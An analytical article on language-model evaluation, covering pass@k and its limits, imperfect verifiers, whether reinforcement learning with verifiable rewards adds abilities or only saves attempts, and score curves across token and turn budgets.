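To benefit from a high pass@k, a user has to find the correct answer among the attempts. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) let DeepMind's AlphaCode system write up to a million programs per problem but submit only ten, to match the conditions of a programming contest. They called the score 10@k, where k is the number of programs written. Pass@k is the special case in which the system may submit every program, so it is an upper bound for any method of choosing which programs to submit.

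AlphaCode chose its ten submissions in two steps. It first ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. No program passed for about one problem in ten, while tens of thousands passed for some others. The system then ran the remaining programs on extra inputs that another model had generated, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. This second step is similar to a majority vote among programs, based on their outputs rather than their code.

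On the validation problems, the best version solved 21.0% with 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Sampling a thousand times as many programs raised the score by 13 percentage points. Without the grouping step, the same model scored 28.2% at 100,000 programs, so better selection helped about as much as sampling ten times as many programs.

In simulated contests against human programmers, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% with at most ten submissions per problem. With no limit on submissions, its ranking improved to the top 48.8%, but it used an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the limit. A contestant learns from each submission whether the program passed the hidden tests, so the second result relies much more on that feedback.

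Brown and colleagues measured the gap between finding a correct answer and selecting it on tasks without an automatic checker. They drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Coverage, their word for pass@k, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, by best-of-n with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

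All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. Further attempts raised coverage by producing correct answers to hard problems, but majority voting didn't benefit because those answers appeared only once or twice in thousands of attempts, too rarely to win a vote.

Coverage at very high k can also be a poor measure of a model's usefulness. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The graders looked only at final answers, so some of those successes may be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 pieces of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on easier school problems and judged over 90% of them valid, but they did not make the same check for Pythia.

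### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Tests and proof checkers can examine every attempt, which avoids the problems of voting. A formal proof checker essentially never accepts a wrong proof, so a higher pass@k there means more solved problems. Ordinary software tests sometimes accept wrong programs, which limits what retrying can achieve.

Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system retries until the verifier accepts something. On each attempt it hands in a correct answer with probability pt and a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it starts again in the same position as before. The accuracy of what it finally hands in is therefore

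accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 0.1, this is 0.3 / 0.37, or 81%. More retries cannot raise it, because the system stops at the first accepted answer and 19% of accepted answers are wrong.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) also derives the accuracy for a limited number of attempts. It equals the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which in this example is 1 − 0.63^N for N attempts.

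| Attempts allowed | Perfect verifier (pass@k) | Verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% |

The imperfect verifier makes little difference with two attempts but lowers the score by 17 points with ten, so an experiment with few attempts can make a weak verifier look harmless.

Only the ratio of f to t affects the ceiling. A stricter verifier that rejects half of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones has the same 81% limit, but the system needs an average of 5.4 attempts to get an accepted answer instead of 2.7. Extra attempts can mostly make up for rejected correct answers, but not for accepted wrong ones.

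The limit is lower when success rates vary between tasks. If half the tasks have a success rate of 55% and the other half 5%, the average is still 30%, but the same verifier gives a limit of 92% on the easy tasks and 34% on the hard ones, or 63% overall. On the hard tasks, most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much this matters in practice. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, as the verifier, and larger sets of tests for the same problems as the answer key. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

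The same paper also examines how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, no program earned nothing, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though compute was assumed to be free. Easy problems get solved in the first few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

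How far this finding generalizes is uncertain. The problems are short, the effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and Stroebl and colleagues do not know what cost ratio applies in any real job. For some models, including Code Llama, false successes rose much more slowly with retries, and the researchers could not explain why.

Weak tests can also inflate a benchmark score, since the same tests are often used for grading. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors they found if they had graded with the original tests. Li and colleagues estimated that in earlier datasets of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all tests were wrong. They reduced this to 4% in their own dataset by adding tests. Each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass, so weak tests inflate pass@100 more than pass@1.

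Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could give different results for the same code. They also ran known correct solutions to 122 problems from Li and colleagues' contest dataset, and for 35 of those problems some of the solutions failed. When a model makes several attempts at such a task, whether one passes depends partly on luck and the quirks of the tests.

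### What later work confirmed and changed

Iyengar reanalysed the published attempts from both studies, along with others, covering 26 models and seven benchmarks, and found the same basic results. On the MATH attempts from Brown and colleagues, majority-vote accuracy stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. Uneven difficulty again limits how much retries add. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate is 27%, which would give 96% coverage in ten attempts if all problems were equally hard, but its actual coverage is 61%.

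The two papers measure false successes differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure how often a passing program is wrong, and find a higher rate for weak models. Iyengar measures how often a wrong program passes, and finds a higher rate for strong models. On HumanEval, Iyengar's rate rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass. About 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model makes far fewer errors.

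An evaluator therefore can't assume that a verifier's error rate for one model holds for the next. Iyengar found that when the verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, resetting the pass mark for each model removed the difference between models. This isn't possible with a fixed set of tests, which has no pass mark to adjust.

The later work also changes the picture of selection levelling off, because more checking helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar examined how eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Six or more of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judgements added 4.8 points when there were 64 candidate answers.

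Better selectors can reach higher accuracy. Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score, reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, however, Weaver reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judgement. The accuracy at which selection stops improving therefore depends on the selector and the benchmark, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

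A selector can lower a system's score. An agent in Iyengar's data fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. When a model checked each fix and discarded those it rated doubtful, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

### Whether pass@k belongs in a headline

Supporters of pass@k see it as a measure of what a model can do at all. *AGPO* (2026) argues that an average over attempts mainly reflects the answers a model tends to settle on, and that majority voting and best-of-n can miss correct reasoning that the model can produce. Researchers therefore use pass@k to study whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that pass@1 and pass@k at high k can move in opposite directions, so it reports pass@k at five values of k from 1 to 256.

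The main objection to pass@k is that few users can achieve the success rate it reports. At large k, the score also stops reflecting reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a different paper from the one about test cases, shows that as k grows, the score approaches the share of tasks with a success rate above zero. A task that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts then counts as much as one it always solves.

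In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) object to pass@k on statistical grounds. They ran eleven models 80 times on each question of four small mathematics contests and measured how many runs it took for the models' ranking to settle. On two of the contests, the ranking by average accuracy settled after about 44 and 27 runs, while the best of the pass@k scores took about 70 and 49.

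Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. It starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. After c successes in n attempts at a question, the estimate is (c + 1) / (n + 2), so three successes in ten attempts gives 33%. The method averages these estimates over all questions and gives a range of uncertainty, called a credible interval. For 30 questions with three successes in ten on each, the average is 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly ±5 points. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

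This method provably produces the same ranking as pass@1 averaged over the same attempts, but it improves on pass@1 by adding an uncertainty interval. With 80 runs per question on the 2025 AIME, it could separate 20 models into at most 11 distinct ranks. In a simulation with 30 questions, it took about 200 runs per question to distinguish success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% with 95% confidence.

However, the case against pass@k is weaker than the title suggests. The reference ranking in these experiments is based on average accuracy over all 80 runs, so it's not surprising that average accuracy reaches it fastest. A pass@8 ranking may differ because it is noisy, or because pass@8 measures the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. The experiments show that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model is right most often, but it isn't designed for that purpose.

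The interval reflects luck in the attempts at these questions, but does not cover how the models would do on a different set. The starting assumption also pulls every estimate towards 50%, so a question the model failed all ten times still gets an estimated success rate of 8%.

Iyengar's method is also Bayesian but keeps pass@k. It estimates from the data how difficulty varies between tasks, then predicts results for many more attempts. With a simulated verifier that sometimes accepted wrong answers, its predictions for up to 8,192 attempts were off by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a simple curve fitted to the early results. For plain coverage, the simple curve did slightly better, with an error of 2.6 points compared with 3.3.

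*What Broke & Why* gives the most sensible rule, which is to choose the score that fits the claim and never switch scores without saying so. A claim about what users will get should use pass@1, or pass^k if they depend on the system repeatedly. For a product that picks among several attempts, the reported score should be the accuracy of the answer it picks. Pass@k is a fair headline score when the task comes with a trustworthy checker, as in formal proof. Otherwise it belongs further down, as a measure of what the model can achieve.

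An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the number of attempts and successes for every task. Anyone can then calculate pass@1, pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts, as well as the Bayesian interval. Majority-vote and best-of-n scores require more data because they depend on what the wrong answers were and which answer the selector chose, respectively.

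## Whether training adds ability or only saves attempts

Developers often present a higher pass@1 after training as evidence that a model can solve harder problems. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 1% of its attempts, and further training raises this to 50%. The old version had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so the training mainly saved attempts. If the old success rate had been zero, the training would have added an ability, but the gain in pass@1 would have been almost the same.

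The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind many reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common version, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. Researchers plot pass@k for the trained model and its base model, the same model before RLVR. If the base model catches up as k grows, the training probably only reduced the number of attempts needed. If the trained model keeps its lead, it may have learned to solve new problems.

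### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images. The largest k was usually 128, 256 or 1,024.

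The trained models led when given only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

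The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, so it could plausibly have written them. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model find correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't extend its reasoning beyond the limits of the base model. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, raised the whole curve.

They acknowledge that lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so they read each model's solutions to the hardest arithmetic problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that lucky guesses don't explain the whole result. Guessing is also unlikely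 to explain the programming results, because a program must pass every test.

The crossing is less universal than the paper's summary implies. In a comparison of six training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three of the six were ahead on the harder Omni-MATH test. The clearest losses came with longer training:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
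|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The Omni-MATH test has 821 problems, so the base model's lead at k = 256 was about seven problems after 150 steps and 43 after 450. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at k = 256 came later.

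### Which crossings survive a statistical test

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) examined whether such crossings could be due to chance. Yang calculated a confidence band for the whole difference between the two curves. Separate error bars at each k would not be enough, because every point on a curve comes from the same attempts and neighbouring points rise and fall together. A crossing counted only if the band showed the trained model ahead at some k and behind at a larger one.

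Yang tested nine public RLVR models at the usual token limits. Only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for testing nine models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence.

Whether the curves crossed depended on the token limit. An attempt that runs out of tokens before answering counts as wrong, and base models run out more often. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one small base model ran out on 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, its RLVR-trained version, and the curves did not cross. On the same 1,000 problems with a limit of 16,000, they crossed, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. With a limit of 32,000, the base model ran out on only 5.6% of attempts, and the crossing was statistically supported.

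Two curves may cross even if they fail Yang's test, since the test may have had too few problems to detect a small difference. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained 1.5B models fell behind their base model. DeepScaleR fell behind somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts. For two 7B models, the data did not support a loss within 128 attempts. Yang also trained four GRPO versions of another 1.5B model, and all four fell behind it at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The effect is therefore real for some small models, but many published plots are too noisy to demonstrate it.

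### Discounting lucky answers

Another reply is that pass@k at large k gives too much credit for rare successes. The 2025 paper *Beyond Pass@k* gives the extreme example of a set of probability questions with only 30 distinct answers. Someone guessing at random among those 30 would have a 97% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 100 tries. The base model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 attempts.

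The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. System A from the earlier comparison, which succeeds 30% of the time on every task, has a Cover@0.2 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of 0%. System B, which always solves the same 30% of tasks, scores 30% on both.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

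At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 256, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.27%.

The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. These results are for integration problems, after training on other kinds of algebra:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
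| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO ranks first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but third on Cover@0.8, behind KL-Cov (a method designed to keep the model's answers varied) and PPO (an older algorithm). A user who needs dependable answers might therefore prefer KL-Cov, even though GRPO's average is higher.

Cover@τ is a useful measure of reliability, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. They already agree that training makes a model more reliable, and a high threshold excludes the rare successes that the dispute is about. On a harder version of the probability questions, the base model still had a strong lead at thresholds below 1% but lost much of its coverage when the threshold rose to 2.5%. Whether it could "solve" those problems depends on whether one success in a hundred attempts counts as solving them.

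A more direct check is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge model accepts the reasoning. By this measure, an RLVR-trained 32B model led its base model at every k they tested, up to 1,024. They argue that RLVR rewards good reasoning even though it checks only answers, because valid reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. This explains why valid solutions would become more common, but it does not show that the trained model can solve problems the base model could not.

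The result of such a check also depends on the judge and on how the base model is prompted. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compares a base model and a trained model that nearly tie at pass@256, with 90.4% and 90.8%. On 50 hard problems, with 192 attempts each, the base model produced an answer with reasoning the judge accepted for 46% of the problems and the trained model for 56%, a difference of five problems. With a second judge, the base model scored 10% when it had to answer without a separate thinking stage and 50% when it could think first. Letting only the trained model think would have made most of that difference look like an effect of training.

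### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that the pattern varies with the task and model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7B and 32B parameters on 92,000 problems from six fields, including mathematics, programming, logic and reading tables. On the AIME, the 7B model's curve crossed its base model's at k = 64, much as Yue and colleagues had reported, but the 32B model stayed ahead of its base model throughout.

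On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. The 7B model levelled off at around 32 attempts, while the 32B model kept improving over the whole range.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had been trained on a lot of mathematics before RLVR but few puzzles of this kind, so they had more left to learn about the puzzles. Their transfer experiments fit this explanation. Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, whereas performance on logic puzzles and tables improved mainly when the training included them. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not control what the base models had learned before RLVR.

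They also found that raising the temperature, or letting the model choose from more possible next tokens, increased the trained model's pass@k at large k. Training tends to make a model's answers less varied, and these settings restore some of the variety. Yue and colleagues had raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but it improved only slightly and still fell behind. Lost variety explains part of the crossing, but probably not all of it.

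### How training can lose a solution

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses the term "pass@k inversion" for a higher pass@1 combined with a lower pass@k at large k. To diagnose it, the paper sorts problems by the base model's success rate. Problems above 60% are easy, and those between 10% and 60% are reachable. Boundary problems are below 10%, but the base model still has more than a 40% chance of solving each one in 256 attempts, which implies a success rate above about 0.2%. Problems with lower success rates are out of reach. The theory predicts that losses will occur mostly among the boundary problems.

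The reason is that each training step uses only a few attempts at each problem. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts and training draws eight at a time, all eight fail 92% of the time. Under GRPO, the model learns almost nothing from a group of eight failures, since no attempt did better than the others. Training on other problems also keeps changing the same parameters, so the rare correct solution may disappear before the model has produced it often enough for training to reinforce it.

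The paper's remedy is to train normally only on problems the base model solves at least once in eight trial attempts, and to keep the model close to its original behaviour on the rest. This reportedly raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH from 68.3% to 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. These figures need independent confirmation. The paper counts an average of 654 lost boundary problems in its 3,000-problem study, but only 201 lost problems of all types. It also describes all its results as new measurements, although the scores for its base model and first GRPO run match those published by Yue and colleagues to the decimal.

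Yang's data support part of this diagnosis, but they don't show a fixed success rate below which a model stops solving a problem after training. One base model solved two AIME problems equally often, on 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one on 105 of 128 attempts and the other on none. On average, training improved the success rate on hard problems. The loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and it still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

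Problems that the model never solves during training provide no successful attempt to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the model needs outside help with these, such as a sequence of problems that leads up to them.

### Counting attempts and rounds

In all of these experiments, the model answers in one go. An agent can also fail because it has too few rounds of tool use. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, it may have to search for the director's name before it can look up the person. Repeating the first search many times helps less than using the name in a second search.

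*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of interaction. When T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. For each T, the tester runs a new set of attempts and applies the usual pass@k estimator.

Their experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three categories of 100 problems. The first was mathematics without tools. The others were questions for a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. Comparison questions needed two independent searches, while bridge questions needed two in sequence, like the one about the director. One version of the model learned by reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, and another learned to imitate worked solutions to the same 200. The table shows how many problems each version solved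 at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds for the search questions:

| Category | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With one attempt, the base model scored 36.3% on the bridge questions and the reinforcement-learning version scored 33.5%. The reinforcement-learning version moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead then grew to four points. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent to solve new problems.

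The differences are too small to support such a firm conclusion. The trained agent solved five bridge questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The imitation-trained model gained five problems in mathematics, which its training did not include, so changes of this size may not mean much. A version saved 150 steps before the end of reinforcement learning solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the base model.

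Sixty-four failures also don't prove that the base model can never solve a problem. If its success rate were 1%, it would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues' explanation is that training shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already had. This is closer to Yue and colleagues' view than Zhai and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is better supported. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two versions solved, the reinforcement-learning version solved nine. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation version also averaged only about 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model. Still, these results come from one training run per method on a single small model.

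In the full results, repeated attempts made up for much of what the base model lost by having fewer rounds. With only one round, it still solved 67 bridge questions within 64 attempts each. But more rounds sometimes hurt. On comparison questions, the base model's pass@1 fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, even though an agent can in theory ignore rounds it doesn't need.

### When the agent has few turns

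Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger differences when they varied the number of turns. They tested agents on four tasks that require repeated interaction and told each agent how many turns it had left. The trained agents led as the number of attempts grew, but their lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows pass@8 for the open model Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO training, at a quarter, half and all of the maximum number of turns:

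| Task (maximum turns) | Base: 25% / 50% / 100% of turns | GRPO: 25% / 50% / 100% of turns |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a navigation game (70) | 34.0 / 49.5 / 58.5 | 31.9 / 58.8 / 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming (10) | 42.8 / 51.6 / 56.8 | 31.5 / 54.5 / 66.5 |
| BFCL, tool use (24) | 4.8 / 23.2 / 37.8 | 3.8 / 27.5 / 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 29.8 / 34.9 / 40.8 | 27.0 / 40.5 / 49.4 |

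The trained agent beat the base model on every task when it could use all the available turns, but with a quarter of them it did worse on every task, by as much as 11 points in programming. A report that gave only the scores with all turns available would present the training as a clear improvement, but a user with a tight limit on turns would be better off with the base model.

Much of the benefit of training seems to come from recovering after mistakes, which an agent with few turns has little chance to do. Zhu and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and its trained version the same half-finished tasks and compared their next actions. In programming, the trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of cases, but this rose to 67.3% when the researchers inserted an error just beforehand. From those error states, the trained model finished 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9%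 for the base model.

The weakness comes partly from training with one fixed turn limit. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during GRPO training, the 8B model's programming score with a quarter of the turns rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, slightly above the base model. With all the turns it scored 66.8%, about the same as before. The reversal at low budgets also depends on the algorithm. With a quarter of the turns, the same model trained with PPO beat the base model on two of the four tasks.

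### What a claim about training should report

These studies suggest that RLVR on familiar mathematics mostly saves attempts, at least for small models, and sometimes leaves the model unable to solve a few problems it could solve before. The evidence that training adds new abilities is stronger for unfamiliar puzzles and for larger models, but still limited. Saving attempts is still valuable, especially to users who cannot check many answers.

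A developer who claims that training added an ability should publish the whole pass@k curve for both the trained model and its base model, from k = 1 to the largest number of attempts they ran. For agents, the report should give these curves at several values of T, including tight limits. Both models should get the same problems, the same token limit, and an equal chance to reason before answering. The report should also state the sampling settings and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens.

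Success counts for each problem show which problems the model started or stopped solving after training, and how strong the evidence for a new ability is. A base model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 4.6% on it, at 95% confidence. If it fails all 1,024 attempts, that upper limit falls to 0.3%.

The same attempts can be reused for every value of k, but each value of T needs its own runs. Zhai and colleagues' grid took about 70,000 attempts per model for 300 short problems. For long agent tasks, a developer may only be able to run a few attempts at each of two or three turn limits. Those runs are enough to show whether a gain depends on a generous budget, but not that the base model could never have solved the problem.

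## Measuring a score at several budgets

A test with one turn limit or token limit gives a single point on a score-budget curve, which plots score against the number of turns or tokens used. Two models can rank differently at different budgets. For example, the 8B agents that Zhu and colleagues trained with GRPO did worse than their base model with a quarter of the turns but better with the full number.

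Brown proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. In a June 2026 essay, he gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which looked little better than GPT-5.4 at maximum spending but much better when both used the same number of tokens.

A newer model's lead over an older one can depend on how many tokens each model uses. Suppose the older model scores 70% at its highest setting, using 80,000 tokens per question, and the newer one scores 71% using 20,000. If the older model scores only 60% with 20,000 tokens, the newer one leads by 11 points when both use 20,000 but by only 1 point when the older model uses 80,000. Someone who wants the best available answer, however many tokens it takes, has little reason to switch, but someone limited to 20,000 tokens per question gets a large improvement.

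### How AISI measured its curves

McFadyen and colleagues measured curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five attempts at every task with oracle feedback and five without, for a total of 23,880 attempts. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI results, which covered a different set of models and always included oracle feedback.

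| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Token cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (jobs at a command line) | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
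| Cyber CTFs (self-contained hacking challenges) | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones (an attack on a simulated company network) | 1, with 32 steps | 5 | 100 million |

The caps cover input, output and reasoning tokens, so they are less generous than they sound. Counted the same way, the 50-turn bug fix described earlier used 2.6 million tokens and cost $1.41 with caching. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports an average cost of around $10 for a hacking attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60.

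A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote, a technique called compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Without feedback, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved and an invitation to refine it or try something different. With oracle feedback, the attempt ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the model received its point score. The scaffold also ended an attempt if the model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row.

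The curve comes from recording when each attempt first reached its best score. Let s be the best score in an attempt (1 or 0 on most benchmarks) and κ the number of tokens used when the model first reached it. For N attempts, the score at budget t is

score(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if attempt i reached its best score within t tokens, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens, and two fail. The score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. One set of attempts therefore gives the score at every budget up to the cap, at no extra cost. A curve built this way can never fall, because an attempt keeps its best score even if the model later does worse.

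### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues looked up the token budget that other evaluators usually use for each benchmark and measured how much the score rose between that budget and their own cap. The usual budget was hard to find because 69% of the 61 sources they checked didn't give one. The last column of this table divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because the gap between them varies greatly across benchmarks.

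| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude from the gains that scores on both software benchmarks have little room to rise beyond typical budgets. This is reasonable for SWE-Bench Pro but misleading for TerminalBench, whose score was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. TerminalBench's score rose only 1.3 points because the cap was 37% above the starting budget.

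That starting budget was also high. TerminalBench limits each task by time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. They measured the gain starting from the top of this range, although the median limit is only 15 minutes. For SWE-Bench Pro, they started from the upper end of a range of 0.5 to 16 million tokens.

*More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 post on the same programme of work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. That range includes the steep part of the curve that the paper's comparison leaves out, which explains most of the apparent conflict between the two.

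The other figure in the post, a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, is probably a relative increase. A lower starting point cannot explain it, because the post's range for Humanity's Last Exam starts higher than the paper's, at 1 million tokens rather than 64,000, and ends at the same 5 million. The paper's score rose by 12 points over its whole range, so it cannot have risen by 22 points over the last part. On FrontierMath, a rise of 11.7 points to a final score of 62.5% is a relative gain of 23%, which is close to the post's figure. If the software figure is also relative, it corresponds to about 13 points.

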